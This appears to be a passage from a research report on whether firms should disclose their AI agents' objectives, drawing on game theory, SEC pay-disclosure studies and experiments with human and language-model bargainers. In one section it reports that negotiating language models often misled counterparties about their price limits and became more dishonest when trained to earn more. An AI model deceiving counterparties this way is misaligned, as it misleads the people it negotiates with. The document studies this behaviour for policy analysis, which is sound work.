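Without an investor, there may be no improvement, or several. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their other methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made token-game improvements substantially more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because players can use payments to argue over who gets the gains.

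A safe Pareto improvement is safe only for the players in the game. If the owners in the quantity market must choose between the two simple objectives in the earlier table, both will distort and earn 288. Committing to sell 15 units each is then a safe Pareto improvement for them, but it reduces consumer surplus from 1,152 to 450. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) defines safe improvement more broadly, allowing other ways of ranking outcomes. A regulator could use a ranking that includes customers, and the matching rules would then not count as a safe improvement.

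### Conditional disclosure

A bargainer may want to reveal a fact only to someone who has promised not to exploit it. Suppose a retailer values a product at 100 and makes the supplier a single offer. There is a 60 per cent chance that the supplier's cost is 20 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 60, and only the supplier knows which. An offer of 60 always succeeds and earns the retailer 40. An offer of 20 succeeds 60 per cent of the time and earns 48 on average, so the retailer offers 20. The supplier then makes no profit, and the deal fails 40 per cent of the time.

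The retailer and the supplier could agree on a price equal to the supplier's cost plus a fifth of the gain from the deal. Every deal would then succeed, and the retailer would earn 51.2 on average and the supplier 12.8. But if the retailer had to take the supplier's word for its cost, a supplier with a cost of 20 could claim 60 and charge 68 instead of 36. If the supplier had to prove its cost to everyone, a retailer that had made no promise would offer only that cost.

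DiGiovanni and Clifton address this problem in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. The supplier's agent could prove its cost only if the retailer's agent had committed to the agreed price formula. An agent that refused to commit would face punishment and not see the information. They prove that equilibria of this kind can reach any feasible outcome that makes taking part worthwhile for each player, given its private information. Forges had proved a similar theorem without conditional disclosure, but it covered only outcomes in which players had no reason to lie about their information.

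The agents must be able to prove what they reveal and commit to how they will use it. They must also avoid waiting for one another to disclose first. A later version, *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, notes that the theorem avoids this circular waiting by having each device recognise particular other devices. This brings back the weakness of text matching, because a device may reject an unfamiliar one that would have behaved identically. The paper therefore also constructs programs that can cooperate more flexibly, based on earlier work by Oesterheld.

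In the supplier's case, conditional disclosure helps customers because more deals succeed. The same technique could let cartel members share their costs with one another while hiding them from a firm that refused to join. A public register would prevent this selective sharing, but it would also leave the supplier unable to protect itself from an uncommitted retailer.

### Mediators for AI agents

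A mediator can help principals coordinate without letting their agents read one another's objectives. In their 2026 position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that mediators should intervene when principals choose their agents' models, prompts and tools, before the agents interact. The mediator might be the platform the agents operate on.

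It could start by restricting the available choices. In one of their examples, two companies choose agents to negotiate a contract. Both do best with a cheap model whatever the other chooses, and one also adds a tool that looks up market prices. Each company earns 3.90. Banning the tool raises their combined earnings from 7.80 to 8.47, but the company that used it earns slightly less, 3.85.

A mediator can also promise payments it never has to make. Suppose two companies want their agents to communicate in the same format, but one prefers ordinary language and the other a structured format. The mediator can promise a large bonus to any company that chooses ordinary language when the other chooses the structured format. Ordinary language is then the best choice for each company whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing. Only the mediator has to see both companies'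 choices.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also analysed data from bargaining between agents built on 13 language models. They predicted that, without mediation, one side would choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both sides to a selection of Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11 per cent. The selection had to exclude Gemini 1.5 Flash, because including it created another equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for following the recommendation, raised the combined payoff by about 30 per cent. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original payoff.

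Developers have since released much stronger models, so a platform would need new data before using these results. The Gemini example shows that a restriction can backfire if the mediator overlooks just one option.

Madmon and Tennenholtz normally measure social welfare by adding up only the principals' payoffs. A mediator maximising that sum in the quantity market would recommend that each firm produce 15 units, as a cartel would. They recognise that mediation may affect people outside the game, and suggest including those people as players when the effects are significant. If the mediator counted customers too, it would recommend 30 units per firm, at a price of 40. The firms would earn nothing, but customers would gain 1,000 compared with the hidden-objective benchmark, enough to pay each firm the 400 it had given up and have 200 left over.

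## What happened when companies had to disclose incentives and commitments

Regulators have required companies to publish details of their purchase contracts, oil reserves and executives' pay, mostly to inform investors. These rules let economists observe how firms behaved once rivals could see each other's incentives and commitments. The pay rule is the closest match to a disclosure rule for AI agents, because a manager's pay formula is an objective.

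### The American rule on executive pay

In 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required listed companies to explain how they decided their top executives' pay. Companies had published the total amounts for decades, but now they also had to state which performance measures counted and what an executive would earn for reaching each target. The rule is a useful test of strategic delegation because the SEC wanted to increase transparency for investors, not to change how firms competed.

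Bloomfield used the disclosure rule to test Fershtman and Judd's prediction. They predicted that firms in quantity-type industries, where rivals retreat from aggression, would start rewarding CEOs for sales once rivals could read the pay plans. The effect would be strongest among firms with the most influence over their rivals and absent in price-type industries, where rivals match aggression. For his 2018 dissertation, Bloomfield followed 866 companies from 2002 to 2009 and recorded whether any part of each CEO's pay depended on a sales target. He could not reliably measure how much weight a plan put on sales before the rule, so a company that doubled an existing sales bonus would show no change.

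Companies whose financial year ended after 15 December had to comply with the rule for fiscal 2006, and the rest a year later, so any effect should appear in the first group a year before the second. Bloomfield also compared quantity-type industries with price-type ones, and firms with large market shares with smaller firms. He used each firm's average market share from before the rule, because a new pay plan could change that share.

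### Sorting real industries

Bloomfield sorted 48 industries in three ways. The first uses quarterly results to estimate whether a firm gains less from selling more when its rivals are selling more. Under the second, an industry is quantity-type if property, plant and equipment make up a large part of its assets, since firms with mines or factories cannot change their output quickly. Under the third, an industry is price-type only if its firms spend heavily on both research and advertising, which suggests they are trying to differentiate their products.

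| Industry | Estimated response to rivals | Fixed capital | Research and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Quantity | Quantity | Quantity |
| Pharmaceuticals | Price | Price | Price |
| Retail | Price | Quantity | Quantity |
| Banking | Quantity | Price | Quantity |
| Computers | Price | Quantity | Price |
| Restaurants and hotels | Price | Price | Quantity |

The three measures agree on only 21 of the 48 industries. Some labels are also surprising. Bloomfield gives shipbuilding as an example of inflexible production, but his fixed-capital measure puts it in the price-type group.

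He sees an advantage in using different measures because the second and third are almost unrelated, so they are unlikely to share the same flaw. His main results hold with all three. Across his observations, the first measure is strongly correlated with the research and advertising measure (0.54) but not with the fixed-capital measure (0.12), although he describes both correlations as strong. Mistakes about individual industries may have little effect on an average over hundreds of firms, but they matter much more to a regulator deciding whether to cover a particular market, such as hotels or banks. The regulator would need evidence about that market.

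### How pay plans changed

In the 2018 version of the study, about 10 per cent of firms in quantity-type industries first adopted revenue-based pay in their first year under the rule, from a base of about 15 per cent. Among firms with above-median market shares, more than 15 per cent adopted it, compared with less than 7 per cent of the others.

These figures count new adopters, and the net change was smaller. Among companies with data for all eight years, the proportion of larger firms using revenue-based pay rose from about 15 per cent to 21 per cent in 2006, while the proportion of smaller firms stayed at around 14 per cent.

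The staggered start gives stronger evidence. Among larger firms in quantity-type industries, use of revenue-based pay rose by about 10 percentage points in 2006 at the companies that had to comply that year. It didn't change at the others until 2007, when it rose by about 12 points. After allowing for fixed differences between firms, Bloomfield estimated that the early group's increase in 2006 exceeded the other group's by 10 to 13 points, depending on how he sorted the industries. In price-type industries, the same comparison gave estimates of 0 to 4 points, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

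He also estimates that a firm with twice another's market share became about 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to use revenue-based pay after the rule, beyond any similar difference in price-type industries. On two of the three measures, larger firms in price-type industries moved slightly away from revenue-based pay. The evidence for that shift is weak, but its direction matches the theory's prediction for firms that set prices.

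The overall level of revenue-based pay fits the theory less well. On the first measure, CEOs had sales targets in about 40 per cent of the observations from price-type industries and only 24 per cent of those from quantity-type industries. If strategic delegation were the main reason for sales targets, they should be more common in quantity-type industries. Boards must often reward sales for other reasons, such as protecting a CEO from swings in costs that nobody can control. Bloomfield's method allows for this by looking at changes within each firm, but a sales target in a single company's filing is not enough to show that its purpose is to influence rivals.

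### Effects on rivals and customers

A sales target affects competition only if the CEO responds to it. CEOs in the 2018 data were about ten times as likely to just reach their sales target as to just miss it, so they seem to have cared about it. Companies also spent about 5 per cent more on production, relative to their assets, after adopting revenue-based pay, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The increase was similar before and after the disclosure rule, as expected if CEOs respond to their targets whether or not rivals can see them.

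The evidence that rivals retreated is weaker. In Bloomfield's estimates, a firm's production costs in quantity-type industries fell by only about 0.9 per cent for each standard deviation increase in its rivals' disclosed revenue-based pay. He reports a fall of 2.6 per cent, but that figure is the difference between quantity-type industries and price-type industries, where costs rose by about 1.8 per cent in the same calculation. A version with controls for industry and year gives a fall of 1.5 per cent. He found no such relationship when he counted all of the rivals' revenue-based pay, including pay they did not have to disclose.

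His measure of rivals' pay is also rough. It can range from 0 to 1 and averages 0.03 when it includes undisclosed plans, although 31 per cent of the observations of firms' own plans include a sales target. The measure may count many rivals as having no sales target only because the data did not cover them.

Even the larger estimate is well below the response in the quantity example, where B cut its sales by a fifth. That example has only two firms, and each agent pursues only its stated objective. A CEO's bonus plan is usually small compared with their shareholding, which rewards profit.

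In *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, Bloomfield (2021) reported the same shift towards revenue-based pay among large firms in quantity-type industries. In this later version of the research, he also found that the shift coincided with higher spending on production and lower margins, which fits the quantity example. But lower margins don't prove that customers paid less, because margins also fall when materials become more expensive.

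Bloomfield (2023), in *Performance Pay Plans, Power and Product Prices*, looked at prices directly, using shop records for about 300,000 products from more than a hundred large American manufacturers. He compared products within one firm at one time, since a company such as Colgate-Palmolive might dominate the toothbrush market but have only a small share of the dish detergent market under the same CEO. When CEOs' pay depended on sales, firms cut prices in the categories where they had large market shares. The cuts were smaller when the pay measure counted some costs, and the effect reversed when it counted all of them.

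Prices fell quickly when a CEO's pay depended on beating competitors' accounting results, which is similar to Miller and Pazgal's negative weight on a rival's profit. Prices fell more slowly after a firm adopted sales-based pay, perhaps because the CEO first had to invest in capacity. An evaluation done a few months after a disclosure rule took effect could miss such a slow change. The price study supports the claim that a manager's objective affects the prices customers pay, but it doesn't test whether publishing the objective makes any difference. Boards also choose pay plans to suit their strategies, so some of the firms may have planned to cut prices anyway.

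### Other reasons for pay plans to change

The 2006 rule may have changed pay plans for reasons unrelated to rivals. Gipper (2016) found in *Assessing the Effects of Mandated Compensation Disclosures* that managers' total pay rose by 15 per cent at the first companies covered, and their cash pay by 8 per cent. The increase was smaller at companies that had to comply later. When a 2012 law let some newly listed companies omit the disclosures, he again found higher pay at companies that made them.

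One of his explanations is that a board that publishes its performance measures in advance cannot easily use its own judgement at the end of the year. Pay then depends more on a fixed formula, and managers want to be paid more for the added risk. Such a board might well include sales among its measures, because sales are easy to count and hard to dispute. Revenue-based pay could therefore increase even if boards were not trying to influence rivals.

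Bloomfield's comparisons make a general move towards formulas an unlikely explanation. Such a move should also have increased the use of earnings and cash-flow targets, and it should have appeared in price-type industries, but he found no similar change in any of these. If the boards of large firms in quantity-type industries had been responding to a new problem in motivating managers, the proportion of pay at risk would probably have changed differently at those firms, and it did not. Gipper's own results support the same conclusion, since he found no additional pay increase for CEOs, the group that Bloomfield studied.

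A cause that affected only large firms in quantity-type industries is harder to rule out. It would have to affect companies with December year-ends a year before the others, which most events that hit a whole industry at once would not do. But companies don't choose their year-ends at random, and Bloomfield accepts that the two groups might react differently to something outside his data.

Some companies may also have already had sales targets and disclosed them only when the rule required it. He dropped about 8 per cent of observations because the disclosures were too vague, but a company that had described its earnings target and not its sales target would still look like a new adopter. This explanation is less likely because fuller reporting should also have revealed more earnings and cash-flow targets, and there was no similar change in those.

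The timing of the reports also raises doubt about whether boards meant to influence rivals. Revenue-based pay increased in fiscal 2006, but rivals could not read the reports for that year until 2007. Boards that wanted to influence rivals must therefore have expected to keep the same measures beyond the first year.

It is also unclear how firmly the disclosures bound boards. A pay adviser told Bloomfield that boards had often departed from their stated goals before 2006, and that having to explain such departures made companies more reluctant to make them. Kim and Shin, in *Enhanced Compensation Disclosure and Ex Post Discretionary Adjustments of Realized Performance*, found that firms often adjust their earnings per share after the fact when deciding bonuses, and that this has become more common since 2006. Such adjustments allow a board to publish a strict formula without being held to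 it.

A board might also choose bonus measures with investors in mind, not only rivals. *Cash-based bonus plans as a strategic communication, coordination and commitment mechanism* describes these measures as a way to show investors the company's strategy and to coordinate its executives. A young company might reward sales to convince investors that it is serious about growth, and any effect on competitors would be incidental.

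Investors who own shares in several competing firms should want less revenue-based pay, because when every firm rewards sales, customers gain at the owners' expense. Bloomfield, Friedman and Kim (2024), in *Common Ownership, Executive Compensation, and Product Market Competition*, found either no relationship between shared ownership and revenue-based pay or a slightly positive one. Mergers between financial institutions, which put some competing firms under shared owners, did not reduce revenue-based pay. Large funds may not get involved in the details of pay plans. If they do get involved, this result counts against the idea that boards use sales targets mainly to gain an advantage over rivals.

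The effect of disclosure on pay levels may depend on who can read the disclosures. Babenko and Wang (2025) found that when the SEC moved company filings online between 1993 and 1996, CEO pay grew 7 to 15 per cent less at the companies whose filings became easier to read. The effect was stronger at companies with unions. A rule intended to inform one group can therefore affect a firm's decisions through another group.

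### Disclosing purchase commitments

The effect of pay plans on rivals is difficult to isolate because the plans serve so many purposes, but purchase contracts serve fewer. Suppose firm A in the quantity market signs a non-cancellable contract for enough materials to make 30 units. If B can see the contract, it cuts its sales to 15 units and A earns 450, compared with 400 without the contract. If B cannot see it, B keeps selling 20 units, the price falls to 50, and A earns only 300.

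Noh (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Reporting on Strategic Investments*, studied an SEC rule that made firms report purchase obligations they had previously left off their balance sheets, including commitments to buy inventory, equipment, research and advertising. Investment rose at firms whose actions were strategic substitutes for their competitors' and fell at firms whose actions were strategic complements. In the second case, a petrol station might avoid a visible commitment to buy a large volume of fuel, because neighbouring stations would expect it to cut its price and would cut theirs first.

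This is better evidence for the theory than a change in one direction would be, because other effects of the rule, such as greater caution among managers who now had to report their contracts, would probably push investment the same way in both kinds of market. The changes were largest at dominant firms, especially those whose investments were hard to reverse. The changes also affected sales growth, profit margins and market share. Noh's result still depends on sorting firms correctly into substitutes and complements, which Bloomfield found difficult.

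A purchase contract commits a company to act, and the supplier can enforce it. A pay plan shows only what a manager will try to achieve, so rivals have to guess how the manager will respond to it. An AI agent's written objective is closer to the pay plan, and a binding spending limit or minimum order is closer to the contract. If a disclosure rule covers both, rivals may respond more to the binding commitments than to the objective.

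### Disclosing facts and prices

Disclosure can also give rivals information that encourages them to expand. In *Disclosure Regulation and Competitive Interactions*, Badia, Duro and colleagues studied North American oil and gas companies, which must report their reserves. When a company announced a larger increase in reserves, its competitors' share prices did worse and the competitors invested more. The announcing companies lost some of their competitive advantage.

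Petroleum and natural gas is a quantity-type industry by all three of Bloomfield's measures. If a report of larger reserves worked only as a commitment to produce more, competitors should have invested less. Badia and colleagues conclude that the reports gave competitors useful information. For example, a large new find might show that a type of rock is worth drilling, and a competitor with land nearby could act on that information.

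A filing about an AI agent could have both effects. In the quantity example, A's disclosed objective leads B to cut its sales from 20 units to 16. If the filing also contains a forecast showing B that buyers will pay 12 more per unit than it had thought, B goes back to selling 20. A regulator who looked only at B's sales would wrongly conclude that the disclosed objective had no effect.

Some governments have made sellers publish their prices, as Denmark did for concrete in the 1990s and Chile did for petrol. A published price shows what a seller charges, but not necessarily why. Publishing prices can help sellers collude by making cheating easier to notice. In the earlier price-setting example, if both firms agreed to charge the monopoly price of 16.5, a firm that secretly undercut its rival could gain about 34 per period until the rival noticed. Once both returned to a price of 11, it would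 earn about 30 less per period than under the agreement. Publishing prices shortens the time in which cheating is profitable. A price rise after such a rule is therefore evidence about monitoring, not about how firms would respond to one another's disclosed objectives.

### From managers to AI agents

A rule on AI agents would probably affect large firms first, as the rules on pay and purchase contracts did. A small firm has little influence over its rivals, whether a CEO or software pursues its objective. Disclosed objectives would also be hard to interpret, as CEO pay was, because an AI agent's preference for sales may have as many innocent explanations as a CEO's bonus.

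The industry labels apply less well to AI agents. A CEO decides how many factories to build, while an AI agent in the same company might only set this week's prices. The CEO may therefore be in a market of substitutes and the agent in a market of complements.

The response could be larger with AI agents for several reasons. A board that distorts a CEO's incentives may weaken the CEO's motivation to control costs, or have to pay more to compensate for the risk. An AI agent doesn't need a salary or a shareholding, so a firm can change the agent's objective without these drawbacks. The new objective may also have a stronger effect, since the agent has no large shareholding that would offset it by rewarding profit. Software can also read every rival's filing on the day it appears, while an executive might never look at a competitor's pay report.

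On the other hand, publishing an AI agent's objective may commit a firm less than publishing a pay plan does, because changing a pay plan usually involves a board, a contract and an explanation in the next annual report. The rules on pay and purchase contracts are therefore better evidence about AI agents whose objectives are hard to change than about those whose owners can rewrite them at will.

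Leaks could also be more serious for AI agents than for executive pay. Before the pay rule took effect, Wells Fargo's assistant secretary warned the SEC in a letter that competitors would use the disclosures to lure away its best employees. Gipper cites the letter as an example of how disclosure might raise pay. A competitor has to pay a manager it hires away, but it can copy an agent's published prompt for free. A firm that had spent months finding an effective objective might therefore oppose disclosure even if it had no plan to influence its rivals.

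A regulator could get clearer evidence about AI agents than Bloomfield could about CEOs. It could collect objectives confidentially for a year before publishing any, so that an old sales target would not look like a new one. It could also choose at random which firms publish first, instead of relying on when their financial years end.

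## What experiments with people and AI agents show

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly choose who sees an agent's objective, and they know each firm's true costs. But an experiment tests a disclosure rule directly only if principals choose their agents' objectives knowing whether rivals will see them. If researchers fix the objectives, they can learn how agents respond to information, but not whether disclosure makes distortion more common. In the experiments described below, principals with human delegates make choices about delegation, while researchers mostly fix the objectives of AI agents.

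### Human delegates in bargaining

*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer.

Suppose the sum is 100 and the responder hires a delegate who is paid only for accepting 60 or more. If the proposer can read this contract, it should offer 60, since the delegate would turn down anything less. If the proposer can't read it, Katz's result suggests that the contract shouldn't affect the offer. But Fershtman and Gneezy found that when the contract was hidden, responders who used a delegate ended up with a smaller share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a low offer.

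When objectives are hidden, some principals may therefore get less than the even split in the earlier bargaining example. If people assume that an unseen agent will accept a poor deal, a principal could gain by disclosing even a plain objective, such as an instruction to reject anything less than half. It isn't clear that people would assume this about software, which they might instead expect to be inflexible.

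Proposers, by contrast, got a larger share when they used a delegate, even though the delegate did not commit them to anything. Responders may have been reluctant to reject unfair offers because doing so would also hurt the delegate. An AI agent has no pay to lose, so proposers who use one may not get this advantage.

Some principals also lie about delegation when nobody can check. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could let a third party decide the split, or decide it themselves and claim the third party had. A significant number made the false claim. A firm could similarly blame its AI agent for an unpopular price that its staff set. This is one reason a filing needs to establish that the agent makes the decisions.

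### Distorted objectives in a quantity market

*Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) tested Fershtman and Judd's prediction in a market almost identical to the earlier quantity example. The price was 60 minus total sales and production was free, so firms earned the same profits as they would if the price were 100 minus total sales and each unit cost 40.

The 72 participants, all students in Berlin, played as owners or managers for 15 simulated years. Each year, owners chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added a bonus of 12 per unit, the equilibrium amount. Everyone in the market saw both contracts. The managers then chose to sell 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. In two versions, they made this choice four times a year to give them time to learn.

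| | Theory | Same rival throughout, four choices a year | New rival each year, four choices | New rival each year, one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' choices that included the bonus | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
| Average sales with a bonus, against a profit-only rival | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| Average sales of that profit-only rival | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |

Owners rarely chose the bonus, with good reason. An owner whose manager sells 28 units earns more than 400 only if the rival cuts its sales from 20 to below about 17.7, which is more than half of the predicted cut. The rivals in the experiment didn't cut their sales. When firms faced the same rival throughout, an owner who alone offered the bonus earned 293 on average, and the other owner earned 272. When both owners rewarded only profit, each earned roughly 420, judging from their average sales.

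Owners seem to have learned this. In the version with a new rival each year and four choices, no owner chose the bonus in the last five years. Huck and colleagues accept that cooperation between owners may explain part of the result. But cooperation in such experiments usually declines over time, whereas profit-only contracts became more common in two of the three versions. They think the main reason is that managers disliked earning less than their rivals and were willing to give up some pay to punish them. They suggest the theory might fit behavior better in markets where firms have different costs, because some inequality is unavoidable there.

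This resentment would not affect a program that simply maximised profit, so it would cut its sales to 16. A language model trained on human writing might behave more like the students. Whether a disclosure rule encourages distortion would depend largely on which of these two ways AI agents behave.

Huck and colleagues made every contract public, so they could show that visible objectives need not become distorted, but not what would have happened with secret contracts. Other experiments give the theory more support. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, tested it with both strategic substitutes and strategic complements. The journal article, *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, reports that principals chose competitive incentives with substitutes, as predicted. With complements, they didn't choose the cooperative incentives the theory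 predicts, perhaps because their agents were already more cooperative than predicted. If AI agents behaved the same way, prices in the earlier price-setting example might be above 11 before disclosure, and a disclosure rule would raise them by less than the calculation suggests.

*Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts* let owners reward either revenue or the firm's profit relative to its rival's, and confirmed some of the theory's predictions. These experiments do not settle whether people will distort a visible objective in a market where firms compete on quantity. They suggest that the answer depends on how the rival's agent reacts, which researchers can measure directly for any AI system.

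### Language models that negotiate

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of language models share a stock of resources over four rounds. Each agent had its own projects, such as one that turned three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents could each send up to five messages before deciding what to take. If they claimed more of any resource than was available, neither earned anything in that round.

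The researchers tested disclosure in 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini by telling both agents the full specifications of each other's projects. Across all conditions, efficiency, the pair's joint earnings as a share of the best possible, rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent. The largest improvement came when the agents' projects conflicted most and each agent kept the same partner. In those games, over-claiming fell from 11.2 to 3.8 per cent of rounds, and efficiency rose from 78.1 to 89.0 per cent.

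But disclosure did not make the agents more likely to find the best joint plan, which they reached in 50.0 per cent of rounds with it and 52.9 per cent without. They tended to agree on something early and stick to it. When a plan was workable but could have been improved, they repeated it unchanged 46.7 per cent of the time with disclosure, compared with 23.1 per cent without. Disclosure also barely reduced how often they abandoned agreements, from 14.8 per cent of rounds to 13.8 per cent.

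Yao and colleagues came closest to disclosing an objective in a smaller trial of 12 games, in which the agents also saw each other's reward functions. The agents found the best joint plan in 31 of 48 rounds (64.6 per cent). However, the sample is small, and the researchers set the reward functions, so no principal had a chance to distort one.

The choice of model mattered about as much as disclosure. In the games with the most conflict, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.7 per cent efficiency and two copies of GPT-5 mini achieved 68.2 per cent, but a pair with one of each achieved 79.8 per cent. This is another reason for a filing to identify the model.

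Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, varied which side knew the other's reservation price (the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept). Each of the five models they tested bargained with a copy of itself over ten cheap groceries. As with the project specifications, the researchers revealed facts about the agents' situations and did not let anyone choose an objective.

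With all five models, an agent that knew both limits got a worse deal than one that knew only its own, although the extra information should have helped. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $2.00 for a bag of rice and the seller would accept $1.00. Based on Claude Sonnet 4.6's average results, the price would be about $1.48 if both knew both limits, $1.29 if only the seller did, and $1.68 if only the buyer did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an ambitious offer and the informed side moving towards it.

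A rule that made only one side disclose its price limit might therefore help that side when models like these do the bargaining. This effect may not last, however. In the study, training models to earn more made them stronger bargainers but also more dishonest. Training both sides together benefited sellers but reduced the total benefit from trade.

Even without this training, informed agents often made misleading claims about their own limits. Their honesty scores averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 0 is an outright lie and 2 means withholding information without lying. GPT-5.2, one of the models being tested, assigned the scores, so the exact values may be unreliable. The results still suggest that a regulator should get an agent's objective from the firm's records instead of asking the agent.

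### Learning price-setters

Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, simulated two pricing agents in a market where demand was sometimes high and sometimes low. They studied disclosure of market conditions, not of objectives. An intermediary either told both agents the level of demand or told them nothing, and each agent always pursued its own firm's profit.

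The agents used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each agent kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the previous round's prices and any information about demand. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as time went on.

Economic theory predicts that disclosure will help patient firms collude and hinder impatient ones. With the demand used in the simulations, two firms that know the level of demand and charge the monopoly price earn 25 between them when it is high and 9 when it is low, an average of 17. If they don't know, the best they can do is charge a price in between and average 16. But a firm gains most from undercutting its rival when demand is high, so firms that care little about future profit must lower their high-demand price to make undercutting unprofitable. When next period's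 profit counts only half as much as this period's, disclosure cuts their joint profit from 16 to 9.

The simulated agents did the reverse. Disclosure raised profits when the agents were impatient and lowered them when they were patient. The reversal also appeared under a second model of demand. Wang and Ye warn that banning firms from sharing market information could therefore strengthen collusion between patient algorithms.

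An owner chooses how patient a Q-learning agent is by setting the weight it puts on future profit. Two firms could both file the objective "maximise profit" while their agents use different weights, and the same demand report could then push their markets in opposite directions. The filing should therefore include the weight.

Partial disclosure allowed higher profits than full disclosure at every level of patience. Under partial disclosure, the intermediary always reported high demand correctly but sometimes reported low demand as high. A trade association that chose what to publish on its members' behalf might therefore do more harm than one that had to publish everything.

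### Manipulating the regulator's choice of rules

In the settings discussed so far, the disclosure rule is fixed before firms choose their agents. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) instead considers a regulator who chooses the market rules after seeing which AI models are available. A firm can then influence the regulator's choice by releasing a model that nobody ends up using.

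In the main example, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain over a fixed sum. The regulator picks whichever of eight sets of rules should give the most equal split. At first, it lets the agents exchange messages and keeps each side's losses from delay private. Alice expects 0.49 and Bob 0.50.

Alice then releases another model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and Bob's payoff would fall to 0.40. The regulator therefore bans messages and requires each side to disclose how much it loses from delay. Neither side uses the new model under these rules, but its release has led the regulator to require disclosure that benefits Alice. She now expects a payoff of 0.52, and Bob expects 0.46.

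Shapira and colleagues ran more than 50,000 simulations of this kind, covering bargaining, trade and persuasion. Making a new model available often helped one side and hurt the other, even though neither side used it in about a third of those cases. Keeping the old rules was risky, because the regulator's chosen measure then got worse in about 40 per cent of cases.

The study uses results from 13 older models to calculate what principals should choose, and does not observe anyone choosing. The example also depends on a very small difference in fairness scores. After Alice's release, the rules with disclosure score 0.990, and the best rules without it score 0.988. A regulator could protect itself by not changing a disclosure rule over so small a difference, especially when the scores are estimates. It should also check which outcomes score well on its measure, since this one gives a perfect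 fairness score when the two sides fail to agree and both get nothing.

### An experiment that would test the rule

A direct test would have people choose an AI agent's objective after learning whether rivals will see it. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Imas and colleagues and by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people customised agents to negotiate for them, often by writing the prompts. Researchers could adapt this approach by paying each person according to their firm's true profit and randomising which prompts rivals can read.

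Experiments on disclosure should compare AI agents whose objectives are disclosed with AI agents whose objectives are hidden. Comparing disclosed agents with human players would mix the effect of disclosure with the effect of using agents. In the bargaining experiment that Zhu and colleagues ran with 243 people, players who acted for themselves gained 21.6 per cent more when others in their group used an AI delegate.

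The researchers could use the two markets from the earlier examples, for which theory gives clear predictions.

| What the rival's agent can read | Price when firms choose quantities | Price when firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 11 |
| A simple objective | 52 | 12 |
| A conditional objective | Up to 70 | Up to 16.5 |

If the agents behaved like the managers in Berlin, the quantity-market price would stay near 60 even if simple objectives were disclosed. Another group could file its objectives only with the experimenter. Its prices should match those in the first row, so any difference would suggest that people choose differently when a regulator is watching.

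The platform would have to lock each objective before the agents act, or the experiment would test whether people believe promises. It should also prevent the agents and their principals from chatting. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, and a conversation before each game raised cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent without revealing any objective. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half their threats to punish. A later version could allow chat, to test whether a locked objective adds more to a threat than to a promise.

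Disclosure could change the market because owners choose different objectives or because rivals respond to the objectives disclosed. A lottery would separate these effects without deceiving anyone. Some pairs of owners would learn that there was a 10 per cent chance of both their objectives becoming public, and other pairs that the chance was 90 per cent. The computer would make the draw after the owners had chosen their objectives.

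In the quantity market, if both owners have cut their agents' perceived cost by *c*, increasing the cut slightly gains an owner about 6.67 − 0.56*c* per extra unit if the objectives become public, and loses the owner 0.5*c* per extra unit if they stay hidden. Weighting the gain and loss by their probabilities gives an equilibrium cut of about 1.3 in the first group and 10.9 in the second. Comparing the groups would show whether people distort objectives because they expect rivals to see them. Comparing public and hidden draws within each group would show whether a rival's agent retreats further from the same objective when it has read it.

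The experiment would need to be larger than the one in Berlin, which had 12 owners in each version. If disclosure raised the share of owners who distort from 20 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 80 independent owners in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Owners who play one another are not independent, so the number needed would be higher.

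The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several current language models and with a simple program that always maximises the objective it is given. If people distorted their objectives only when facing the simple program, the theory would be right about principals but wrong about the agents that firms use.

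## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

Suppose a haulage firm uses an AI agent to decide how many lorries to run, and the agent has instructions to value market share as well as profit. A rival that read those instructions might run fewer lorries of its own. The firm's managers might discover that a software supplier had added the preference without telling them. A competition authority might check whether other hauliers' agents have the same preference. A disclosure rule can give the instructions to some of these readers and keep them from the others.

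### What each reader can do with an objective

| Reader | What it can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals and counterparties | Retreat, match the firm's behaviour or hold out for better terms | Distortion becomes profitable, or others exploit the agent |
| The agent's own user | Correct the objective, approve purchases one by one or switch to another agent | Rivals may see the same notice |
| Regulators | Test the agent, compare firms' filings and impose fines | Filings may leak or go unread |

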